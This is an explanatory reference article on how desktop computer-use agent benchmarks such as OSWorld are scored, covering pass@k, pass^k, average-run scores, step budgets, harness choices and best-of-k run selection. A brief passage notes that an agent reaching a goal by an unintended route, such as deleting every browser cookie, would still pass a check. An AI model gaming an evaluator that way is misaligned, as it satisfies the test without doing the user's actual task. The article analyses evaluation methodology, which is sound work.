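# Pass@k, average-run scores and step budgets in computer-use benchmarks such as OSWorld

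## How a desktop benchmark turns agent runs into a score

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by taking in screenshots and responding with clicks, keystrokes and, in many set-ups, code. OSWorld, a popular benchmark, tests these agents on several hundred small office and system tasks. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it completes.

The same agent can finish a job once and fail it the next time, so its percentage score depends on how many times it tried each job and how the testers combined the results. Pass@k and average-run score are two ways of combining them. The score also depends on the step budget, which limits how long each try can last.

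### One task from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which a user asks to be rid of "all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". A program on the host computer reads the task's configuration file and starts a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer, here running the Linux system Ubuntu. The program restores a saved snapshot of that machine, copies in any files the task needs and opens the right windows.

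Set-up can depend on timing. Another task asks the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, explains that the configuration moves the cursor to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, which works only if the word processor has finished loading.

The agent now gets the instruction and a first observation, usually a screenshot of the whole desktop at 1920 by 1080 pixels. It responds with an action written in Python, such as a right-click at a given pixel. The virtual machine executes the code, and the agent gets a new observation. One observation and the agent's response to it make up a *step*. Some set-ups let the agent bundle several actions into one response, which complicates the count. The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE or FAIL, or when it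 exhausts the *step budget*, the maximum number of steps the testers allow. Xie and colleagues allowed 15. The whole attempt, from restored snapshot to final grade, is a *run*.

Grading starts once the agent has stopped. The host program does some cleanup, such as saving open files, and then extracts the machine state relevant to the task, in this case Chrome's cookies. A script called the *evaluator* checks whether any Amazon cookies remain. The run scores 1 if none remain and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions for their tasks, because a cookie check can't be used to grade a spreadsheet or a photo edit. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the user asks for a feature that the software lacks, and the agent scores on these only if it outputs FAIL.

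The evaluator checks only the end state. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, points out that an agent is not penalized for reaching the target by an odd or unintended route. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, for example, would also pass the cookie check.

The *harness* is everything around the model in this loop: the prompt, the tools, the screenshot size, the token limits, the memory handling and the stopping rules. Xie and colleagues, for example, showed the model only its three most recent observations and actions. Even trivial choices can affect results. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information*, a set of notes on testing an early computer-use model, reports slightly better performance with the desktop's dock on the right of the screen than on the left.

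Other choices, such as how the agent receives the contents of the screen, can affect the score substantially. In the 2024 results, the best score, 12.24%, came from GPT-4 working from a text description of the screen's buttons and menus. The best agent that used only screenshots reached 5.80%. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together, even when the headline mentions only the model.

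### Three versions of OSWorld

The original April 2024 release of OSWorld has 369 tasks in everyday open-source software, such as a browser, an email client, an office suite and an image editor. Most tasks are short, with a median of six elementary actions, such as a click or a text entry, according to an analysis cited by Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's own count, an agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely from a text terminal, and in a further 30% it can replace much of the intended mouse work with scripts.

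Xie and colleagues also tested computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the particular programs before. The students completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%), with a median time of just under two minutes. This figure is still cited as "human performance", but it needs some care because the students were new to the software, and Epoch AI suspects that their failures reflect a mix of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and broken tasks. Several models now score well above 72%, but on a repaired version of the benchmark, so their scores are only loosely comparable with the students'.

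OSWorld-Verified, released in July 2025, is the repaired version. XLANG Lab had collected some 300 complaints from AI companies and other users about changed websites, vague instructions and evaluators that rejected correct work. A team of about ten spent roughly two months on fixes. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the evaluators and reworded tasks only when necessary, but Epoch AI compared the versions and found that the update altered most task instructions, and that about another 10% changed in the following months. Either way, scores from before and after July 2025 come from different tests.

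Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks use Google Drive, and they often fail to start because of network or login problems unrelated to the agent. On the benchmark's official page, *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab therefore lets testers either configure those eight by hand or drop them and run 361, and asks them to say which they did. The choice can change a score by more than a percentage point. An agent that completes 300 of the 361 tasks scores 83.1%. On the full set, it would score 83.5% if it also passed all eight Drive tasks and 81.3% if it failed them all.

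By mid-2026 the best models were completing more than 80% of these tasks, and XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder successor. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks and a higher step budget of 500. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Claude Opus 4.7, restricted to one action per step, averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps on the original benchmark.

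In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and get an employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another language model.

OSWorld 2.0 scores each task against a list of weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average, because a single pass-or-fail result on tasks this long would give 0 both to an agent that did nothing and to one that forgot one attachment. It reports two numbers. *Binary completion* is the share of tasks in which the agent satisfied every checkpoint. *Partial score* is the average share of checkpoint weight the agent earned per task. With 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that misses one earns a partial score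 of 96% on that task and a binary score of 0.

The gap is large in practice. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had 20.6% binary completion and a 54.8% partial score.

The evaluator is also less mechanical than before, with 11.53% of the total score coming from a language model's judgements, for instance on whether an email suits its context. The paper uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 both for these judgements and for the simulated user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a rival agent set-up, reports results on the same 108 tasks but uses a Qwen model in both roles. It also gives its agent a command line, while most of the official baselines rely on the graphical interface. Two scores reported for "OSWorld 2.0" may therefore come from different judges as well as different agents.

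Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August, lists an agent framework called Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 as the best single model at 86.0%. Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in early December 2026, with 44.33% binary completion and a 77.67% partial score. Neither leaderboard includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the state of the art may well be higher.

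A reader looking for newer numbers has to check which of the two measures each one uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for that model and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. These are partial scores on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Comparing them with the 44.33% above would suggest a large lead that OpenAI does not claim.

### The table behind every score

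Suppose testers put one agent through a whole benchmark several times. This reference calls each pass through the task set a *full run*. The testers can record the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each full run. Each cell holds 1 if the agent completed the task in that run and 0 if it did not. Here is an invented example with five tasks and four full runs.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Share of runs that succeed |
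| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Score of the full run** | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% | **50%** |

(Real tables are a little messier. Some of the original OSWorld evaluators can return a fraction for work that is partly right, and the checkpoints of OSWorld 2.0 do so routinely. For binary completion, anything below 1 becomes 0.)

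Every published score summarizes a table like this, and different summaries of the same runs give different scores. The average over all twenty cells is 50%. Reporting only the best full run gives 60%. Counting a task as done if any of its four runs succeeded gives 80%, which is pass@k with k equal to 4. Counting it only if all four succeeded gives 20%, which is pass^k with the same k.

Often a benchmark score comes from a single run. Yutori's list gives the number of runs behind each result, and for nine of the ten highest-placed single models that number is 1. The standard deviation listed for those nine is 0.0, but one run has no spread to compute, so the figure does not show that the agents perform identically every time.

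Cost is one plausible reason for running each task only once. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that the best configuration costs about $72 per task, so a single run of all 108 tasks costs nearly $8,000.

The table also helps check scores whose origin is unclear. One complete column of 108 binary cells can produce 43.5% (47 tasks) or 44.4% (48 tasks), but not the 44.33% at the top of Snorkel AI's board. Completing 43 of 97 tasks would give 44.33%, which would fit a run in which eleven tasks dropped out, though the board lists no denominator. The board also lists Claude Opus 5 a second time, with the same effort level and tool setting, at 31.43%. The two rows may differ because of the harness, the tasks counted or chance, but the board gives no explanation.

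R&D World (2026) cites Anthropic's own OSWorld-Verified score of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, one point below the 86.0% in the official results. This is a small discrepancy, equivalent to fewer than four of the 361 tasks.

Testers want to know the *per-task success probability*, written *p*, which is the chance that a given agent succeeds at a task in one run under fixed settings (the same model, harness and step budget). They can't observe *p* directly, so the last column of the table gives an estimate. With four runs, that estimate is rough. If *p* is 0.5, the agent will succeed in exactly three of four runs a quarter of the time, and the task would then look like task B.

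A single column is even less informative about any one task, because it contains only a 1 or a 0 for that task. Averaged over hundreds of tasks, it gives a reasonable estimate of the mean of *p*, but it hides how *p* varies from task to task. An agent that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails the rest should score about 50% on a full run, and so should an agent with an even chance at every task, so one column can't distinguish them. A second full run would distinguish them, because the first agent would repeat its results exactly, while the second would change its result on about half the tasks and still score close to 50%. The difference matters to someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it.

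## Pass@k, the average over runs and pass^k

The best way to summarize an agent's runs depends on how the agent will be used. The average over runs suits someone who lets it try each job once. Pass@k suits someone who can give it ten tries and keep the best result, and pass^k suits someone who repeats the same job every week without checking the outcome.

| Measure | What it is | Question it answers |
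| --- | --- | --- |
| Average-run score | Share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks | If the agent tries a task once, how likely is it to succeed? |
| Pass@k | Chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks | If the agent gets k tries, how likely is it to succeed at least once? |
| Pass^k ("pass hat k") | Chance that all k runs at a task succeed, averaged over tasks | If the agent does the same task k times, how likely is it to succeed every time? |

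If an agent has the same probability *p* of completing a task in every run, and the runs are independent, the average-run score for that task estimates *p*. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, is pᵏ.

Pass@k became popular through code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. For three sample problems, the paper gives single-attempt success probabilities of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Ten attempts would raise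 these to nearly 100%, 84% and 5%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k three years later in *τ-bench*, which tests agents on customer-service jobs for a simulated shop and airline. They argued that such work requires consistency. A customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped if the agent would have handled it correctly on another try. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

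### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Suppose an agent made n runs at a task and c of them succeeded. The obvious estimate of *p* is c/n.

For pass@k, testers could make exactly k runs and check whether any succeeded. That estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but it is noisy because each task contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead made more runs than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100) and used all of them:

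pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n recorded runs, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those picks that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random pick contains only failures, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. If there are fewer than k failures, the fraction is 0 and the estimate is 1.

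Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k in the same way, by counting the picks that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Testers calculate these values for each task and then average over tasks. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n. When k equals n, the pass@k average is the share of tasks with at least one success, and the pass^k average is the share with no failures. Neither formula works when k is greater than n, so five runs per task are too few to estimate pass@10.

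Task C in the invented table above had two successes in four runs. Those runs form six pairs. Five pairs contain at least one success, so the task's pass@2 is 5/6, and one contains two successes, so its pass^2 is 1/6. Over all five tasks, pass@2 is 66.7%, pass^2 is 33.3% and the average over runs is 50%.

The formulas are unbiased because any k runs, picked without looking at their results, are k independent runs. The probability that they all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is one minus that probability. Averaging over every possible set of k runs keeps the same expected value and removes some of the noise.

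Suppose an agent succeeds in two of five runs and the testers want pass@3. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, and only one of them consists of the three failures, so the correct estimate is 0.90. Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead gives 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784. This is too low because it is equivalent to putting each run back before drawing the next, so the same failed run can be counted two or three times.

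A single case can't show which estimate is biased, and this one can mislead. If *p* is 0.4, the true pass@3 is 0.784, and the shortcut happens to be exactly right. But the agent won't always succeed in two runs out of five. Averaged over all possible counts, from zero to five successes, the counting formula gives 0.784 and the shortcut gives about 0.700. The shortcut's average is too low because its estimate falls further below the true value when the agent is unlucky than it rises above it when the agent is lucky.

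Chen and colleagues found that the underestimate persists even when n is more than five times k. The underestimate shrinks as n grows, so an agent can seem to improve just because its testers ran it more times.

The shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. With the same *p* of 0.4 and five runs, the true pass^3 is 0.064, but (c/n)³ averages about 0.124, almost twice as high. Using the shortcut for both measures therefore tends to understate an agent's chance of succeeding at least once in k tries and overstate its chance of succeeding in all k.

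### Two agents that swap places

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. Agent A always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average-run score | 60% | 50% |
| Pass@2 | 60% | 75% |
| Pass@5 | 60% | 96.9% |
| Pass^2 | 60% | 25% |
| Pass^5 | 60% | 3.1% |

Agent A has the higher average score, but B has the higher pass@2. B leads by 37 points on pass@5 and trails by 57 on pass^5. B's developer could truthfully advertise its pass@5 score of 96.9%, even though B would almost certainly fail at least once if given the same task five times.

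Pass@k and pass^k can't be calculated from the average alone, because they also depend on how *p* varies across tasks. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks in every run matches B's 50% average, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%.

For k equal to 2, the relationship is exact. Let m be the average of *p* over tasks and V its variance, a measure of how widely *p* differs from one task to another. Then:

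pass@2 = m + [m(1 − m) − V]

pass^2 = m − [m(1 − m) − V]

Pass@2 is as far above the average as pass^2 is below it, and the distance shrinks as V grows. For Agent B, V is 0 and the distance is 25 points. For Agent A, V is 0.24, which equals m(1 − m), so the distance is 0. For larger k, the two distances are no longer equal, but for a given average, pass@k is still highest and pass^k still lowest when every task has the same *p*. Both still equal the average when every task has a *p* of either 0 or 1.

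Pass^k measures the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k runs, not the chance that it completes k different tasks. Agent A's pass^5 is 60% because it completes six of its ten tasks on every run. If a user gave it five different tasks from a large pool with the same mix, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A high pass^k alone therefore doesn't show that an agent can reliably handle a varied workload.

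### How often a real desktop agent repeats its successes

Real agents fall between A and B. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3, a harness for desktop work, with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. Pass@10 was about 78% and pass^10 was about 36%.

Because k equals the number of runs here, the figures divide the benchmark's tasks into three groups. The agent solved about 36% of tasks in every run and about 22% in none. The remaining 42%, which it solved in only some runs, is the difference between pass@k and pass^k.

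An earlier paper on the same agent, *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It reports an average of 62.6% over ten runs with GPT-5 on 361 tasks. Of those tasks, 159 (44%) had at least one success and at least one failure.

If every task had a *p* of 0.626, pass@10 would be above 99.9% and pass^10 below 1%. The actual figures are much closer together, so most of the agent's average comes from tasks that it solves reliably. It solves another large group of tasks only sometimes, and the averages imply a success rate of roughly 60% on them.

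"Every time" and "never" refer only to those ten runs. An agent with a *p* of 0.9 has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten runs, and one with a *p* of 0.05 has a 60% chance of failing all ten. With more runs, some tasks that had always succeeded or always failed would show mixed results. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore widens as k grows, so two agents' gaps are comparable only at the same k.

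*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* also gives figures for several models over three runs. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Pass^1 (the average) | Pass^3 | Pass^3 as a share of pass^1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
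| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 55% |

The last column answers a practical question. If a user has seen the agent complete a randomly chosen task once, how likely is it to complete the same task on the next two tries? For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the answer is 87%, and for OpenCUA it is not much better than a coin toss. In this group, the models with higher averages also repeat their successes more reliably, though five models are too few to make a rule of it. (GPT-5 with Agent S3 averages 57.6% here and 62.6% in the earlier paper, so it is safer to compare figures within one paper than across the two.)

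Harder tasks can widen the gap between pass@k and pass^k in relative terms. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents planning and scheduling problems to solve by writing code, and ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on each. On the 32 easy tasks, the average was 39.6%, pass@3 was 56.3% and pass^3 was 21.9%. On the 34 hard tasks, the average was 13.7%. The agent solved 11 of the hard tasks at least once (32.4%) but only one in all three runs (2.9%). One of the three runs was chosen because it resembled the main results, which may have made the runs look more alike.

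### What pass@k assumes, and whether desktop work fits

Pass@k describes a real benefit only if the runs are independent, each starts from the same clean state, and someone can recognise a success. Desktop work often meets none of these conditions. Programming problems with unit tests meet them well, because the programmer can discard a wrong function without harm and use the tests to choose which attempt to keep.

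Benchmarks make runs nearly independent by restoring a saved virtual machine before each one. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* points out that outside a benchmark, several agents working at once on a user's live desktop can interfere with each other. Separate virtual machines don't fully solve this if the agents share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart, because one agent may empty the cart that another is filling. Runs can also be linked by when they happen. If a website is down for an afternoon, ten runs made that afternoon will all fail because of the same outage, and the task will wrongly look impossible.

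The clean restart is a bigger problem, because a benchmark can undo everything a failed run did and a user usually can't. The agent may have emailed the wrong person, deleted a file or submitted an expense claim with a missing receipt. A second attempt then starts from a worse position, and even if it goes perfectly, the email has still been sent. Sometimes the first attempt helps, as when it has already found the right document. Either way, the second attempt's chance of success is no longer the *p* that the benchmark measured.

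Suppose Agent B, which has an even chance of success at every task, does irreversible damage in one out of five failures. A user lets it try up to five times, stopping at the first success or the first damage. On a benchmark that resets the machine, pass@5 is still 96.9%. For the user, the chance of success without damage is about 82%, and the chance of damage is about 16%.

The third assumption is that this user knows when to stop. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" pick the best attempt. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the oracle. When they instead submitted the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. So this method submitted a wrong attempt for more than two-fifths of the problems that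 had a correct one among the hundred.

On OSWorld, the evaluator script is the oracle, but a user at an ordinary desktop has no such script. Another model can judge the attempts instead, and the next section covers the results.

Evaluation scripts also make mistakes, which distort pass@k and pass^k more as k grows. If a script wrongly accepts 2% of failed runs, an agent that can't do a task will have a pass@10 of 18%. If a script wrongly rejects 2% of successful runs, a perfect agent will have a pass^10 of 82%.

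An agent passes OSWorld's thirty impossible tasks by outputting FAIL. If it does so in one run out of five on such a task, its pass@10 on that task would be 89%, even though it usually doesn't identify the task as impossible.

These assumptions matter for a claim in *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an agent from the French company H Company. The agent scored 60.1% on OSWorld, with a pass@5 of 72.0% and a pass@10 of 77.0%. The paper concludes that with multiple attempts the agent exceeds human performance, which it puts at 72.4%. But the human figure counts one result per task. The students in the original OSWorld study did not get ten attempts at each task, each on a fresh machine, with a script to select the best one. The agent's comparable score is 60.1%, which is 12.3 points below the human figure.

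### The case for pass@k

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, criticized pass@k in a 2026 blog post titled *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. There is reason to be suspicious of the metric, because the chance that every run fails shrinks exponentially with k. A large enough k will therefore make any agent look good on any task that it can occasionally solve.

Pass@k still measures some things that the average doesn't. Its assumptions are reasonable for some jobs, even on a desktop. An agent that reformats a copy of a spreadsheet can start again from the original, and the user can check the result in seconds if they know what the totals should be. If the runs are also cheap, pass@k is close to the success rate the user will experience.

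Pass@k also shows which tasks an agent can complete at least some of the time. Andreux and colleagues found that allowing ten attempts raised their agent's score from 69.6% to 84.9% on WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks. They present this as a measure of what the agent can do at all, and say explicitly that it doesn't make a single run more reliable. They infer from the variety of successful routes that most of the remaining failures come from wrong turns along the way, not from systematic errors in reasoning. A developer would address wrong turns by improving recovery or search, but may need to add a new skill if the agent fails a task every time.

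Pass@k can also show whether different models fail at different tasks. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, four runs with GPT-5 solved 74.7% of OSWorld tasks at least once, and four with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.5%. Two runs with each model, also four runs in total, solved 79.1%. One run with each of four models solved 80.5%, even though one of them was the much weaker GPT-5 Mini. Some tasks that look impossible when only one model is tested are therefore just too hard for that model.

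Training is another reason to measure pass@k. Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful behaviour more likely, which is easier when the model already succeeds sometimes. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k means there are successes to learn from. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) accepts this as a motive for further training but warns that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" the results. Pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model. Training may fail to make the rare successes common, and it may also teach the model to solve tasks it never solved before.

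Repeated runs can also expose faults in the benchmark, since a task that no run solves may have wrong instructions or may just be very hard. While building their shop tasks, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each task, then checked every task with a success rate at or near zero.

A high pass@k can also come partly from the model's settings. Chen and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied attempts are more likely to include at least one success. If a developer tunes the settings separately for each measure, the gap between the two scores no longer shows how inconsistently one fixed agent performs.

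### Two uses of "pass@1"

Pass@1 is the chance of success in a single run, averaged over tasks. Published pass@1 scores can be based on different numbers of runs. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), most researchers run the agent once per task and report the share of tasks it completed. Others average several runs. Yao and colleagues made at least three per task for their main results.

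Code generation has the same ambiguity. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a programming benchmark, notes that pass@1 scores are reported for most code models, but the number of samples used to compute them varies widely. StarCoder's developers, for instance, used 200 samples per problem for open-source models and 20 for models they accessed through an API.

The score from one run and the average score over ten runs are both unbiased estimates of the same quantity, but the average is more precise. A later section gives the size of the difference.

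The main results table in *ORAgentBench* gives the same pass rate, 27.10%, for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The Kimi figure comes from one run, in which the model passed 29 of 107 tasks, while the DeepSeek figure is an average over three runs, with 87 successes in 321 attempts. The caption explains this difference, but anyone who copies the column into another table will probably leave the caption out.

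The pass@1 label also doesn't show how much an agent retried within a run. *Surfer 2* includes a validator, a second model that checks each answer the agent proposes. If the validator rejects an answer, the agent gets feedback and continues on the same machine. The agent may therefore make several attempts before the evaluator scores the task, and the whole process still counts as one run. This is legitimate because the validator can't see the evaluator's verdict and any changes the earlier attempts made to the machine remain. But retrying takes extra time and model calls, so two agents with the same pass@1 may have done very different amounts of work.

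## Selecting the best attempt or the best full run

"Best of ten" can mean three different things in a report on a computer-use agent.

In pass@10, the evaluator script checks all ten attempts at a task and counts the task as done if any of them passed. In *best-of-10 selection*, a judge that can't see the evaluator's verdict picks one of the ten attempts, and only that attempt counts. To report the *best full run*, testers put the agent through the whole benchmark ten times and publish the highest score.

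The score depends heavily on whether the best attempt or the best full run is selected. The results below compare the two for Agent S3 with GPT-5 on 361 OSWorld tasks, with up to 100 steps per run.

| How the testers use ten runs | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Average over runs | 62.6% |
| Best full run | about 64.9% |
| Best-of-10 selection | 69.9% |
| Pass@10 | about 79% |

The average and the selected score come from *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. The other two are estimates, derived below.

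### How a judge picks one run out of ten

The selection method in that paper is called Behavior Judge. It works in four stages.

1. Ten copies of the agent attempt the task, each on its own virtual machine, starting from the same state. The runs differ because the model's output is partly random.
2. A model that can read images looks at the screenshots from before and after each action and writes down what changed. For clicks and drags, the software marks the pointer's position on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged view of the area around it from the second. It takes the second screenshot three seconds after the action, so that a slow page has time to load.
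3. These notes, together with the first and last screenshots, make up a *behavior narrative*, a short account of what the run did to the computer. If the agent clicked just beside the Save button and carried on as if it had saved the file, the narrative should show that nothing happened.
4. A judge model reads all ten narratives in a single multiple-choice question, compares the facts in them and chooses one run. The evaluator's verdict on that run becomes the score for the task.

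The judge gets some quite specific rules but not the right answer. For example, an agent should preserve a spreadsheet's formatting and close Chrome's settings tab so that changes take effect. If no run satisfies the request, the judge should prefer one that declared the task impossible. That last rule helps on OSWorld, which has thirty impossible tasks, but may help less elsewhere.

The method does work on other benchmarks, though. Choosing among three runs per task raised Agent S3's score from 50.2% to 56.6% on WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks, and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks.

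### How much of the available gain the judge captures

A judge can only help on tasks where some runs succeed and others fail. If all ten runs succeed or all ten fail, the judge's choice makes no difference. Agent S3 with GPT-5 had 159 tasks with mixed results, and the judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of them, or about 125.

This is enough to estimate pass@10. The selected score of 69.9% corresponds to about 252 tasks. Subtracting the 125 mixed tasks leaves about 127 on which every run succeeded. A perfect judge would have completed those 127 and all 159 mixed tasks, 286 in total, which is 79% of the benchmark. (The later reliability paper on the same agent gives a pass@10 of about 78%.)

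Perfect selection would therefore have added between 16 and 17 points to the average of 62.6%. The judge added 7.3 points, a little over two-fifths of that possible gain.

The average implies that a run picked at random on the mixed tasks would have succeeded about 62% of the time. The judge's 78.4% accuracy is therefore an improvement of about 16 percentage points over random selection.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that the judge is more accurate than this. They inspected the 35 tasks on which the evaluator had rejected the judge's choice and decided that the judge had failed on only 12. They attributed the other 23 to evaluator scripts that accept only one predefined solution. By their count, the judge's accuracy rises to 92.8% and the overall score to 76.3%.

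That correction came from rechecking only the choices that the evaluator had rejected, so it would have missed any wrong results that the evaluator had accepted. A more generous reading of the tasks would also raise the 62.6% average, since the same scripts graded every run. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the judge with the whole difference between 76.3% and 62.6%.

In eight of the 12 remaining failures, the written narrative of the run was wrong. For example, on a task that asked for more vibrant colours in a photo, the model that wrote the narrative missed a minus sign and recorded a vibrancy setting of −17 as 17. In the other four, the agent changed a file by running code, failed to notice that this had worked, and then overwrote the change by hand. The judge preferred these runs to ones that ran the code and stopped, apparently because a longer series of visible actions makes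 a fuller narrative.

### Why comparing runs works better than grading them

How much selection helps depends heavily on the design of the judge. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, averages 49.8% with Agent S3. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues first tried selecting among ten of its runs with an adapted version of WebJudge, an earlier judge for web tasks. They scored each run from 1 to 5 and chose the highest, breaking ties at random. This raised the result only to 50.4%, while Behavior Judge raised it to 60.2%.

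WebJudge fails here even though it agrees with human graders 85% of the time. A judge can reach a high agreement rate by recognising obvious successes and failures, which helps little in choosing between ten similar runs at the same task. A five-point scale probably also produces many ties.

Most of the improvement seems to come from showing the judge all the runs together. The judge scored 56.0% when it compared runs using only screenshots, 55.0% with short summaries of each run, and 56.8% with captions for individual screenshots. With the narratives, it scored 3.4 points higher than with captions.

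### A higher pass@k can come with a lower selected score

Pass@k is the most that selection could achieve, but it may not predict what selection will achieve. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran their judge on the four-run mixtures of models described earlier.

| Source of the four runs | Pass@4 | Score after selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 69.9% |
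| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two runs each | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 Mini, one run each | 80.5% | 68.4% |

The four-model mixture has the highest pass@4, but its selected score is lower than Claude Opus 4.5's alone. Adding weaker models gives the judge a few more tasks with at least one success, but also more failures to reject. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same pass@4, yet their selected scores differ by 3.4 points.

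The paper's best result, 72.6%, uses ten runs, five from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5. Opus writes the narratives and GPT-5 picks the winner. Claude Opus 4.5 alone averages 66.0% over five full runs with the same harness, according to Yutori's copy of the official results, so mixing the two models and selecting among their runs together add 6.6 points to the better model's score.

The paper describes 72.6% as surpassing human performance, which it puts at 72.36%. The difference is less than one task out of 361. The comparison also has the same flaw as Surfer 2's, because the students didn't get ten attempts.

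### Is a selected score legitimate?

I think best-of-k selection is a fair way to build an agent, provided the results are clearly labeled as best-of-k. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't rely on an answer key. A company that runs agents on virtual machines could start ten copies and keep only the machine a judge picks. The score of the selected runs estimates how often that company would get a finished task, so it is the average-run score of a larger system made up of ten agents and a judge.

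However, the company would have to be able to discard the other nine attempts, which it couldn't do if the task were to send an email, because all ten agents would send it.

Cost is the more general objection. One run of Agent S3 with GPT-5 costs $0.72 per task on average, so ten cost $7.20. Narratives and judging add between $0.14 and $1.13, depending on whether the $0.11 that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list for narratives covers all ten runs or just one. The full system therefore costs ten to twelve times as much as a single run. It completes about 26 more of the 361 tasks, at an extra cost of roughly $90 to $105 for each, which is worth paying for an important tax form but not for renaming a folder.

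Four GPT-5 runs with selection scored 66.5%, achieving more than half of the ten-run gain at about 40% of the cost. If the runs happen in parallel, writing and judging the narratives adds only about 11 minutes to the roughly 15 minutes an average run takes.

A selected score is also a poor measure of the base model, the model that operates the computer. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, averaged 33.3% over ten full runs with Agent S3. The score rose to 40.9% when Qwen also wrote the narratives and judged them, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both. The runs were of the same quality in each case, so more than half of the 18-point gain came from using GPT-5, a stronger model, instead of Qwen in those two roles.

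The official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard shows this in a column headed "Multi-rollout" (a rollout is a run). In Yutori's copy, the two Agent S3 entries with ten runs per task are marked "Yes", and the Agent S3 entries without selection are marked "No". The top entry, at 90.2%, is also marked "No".

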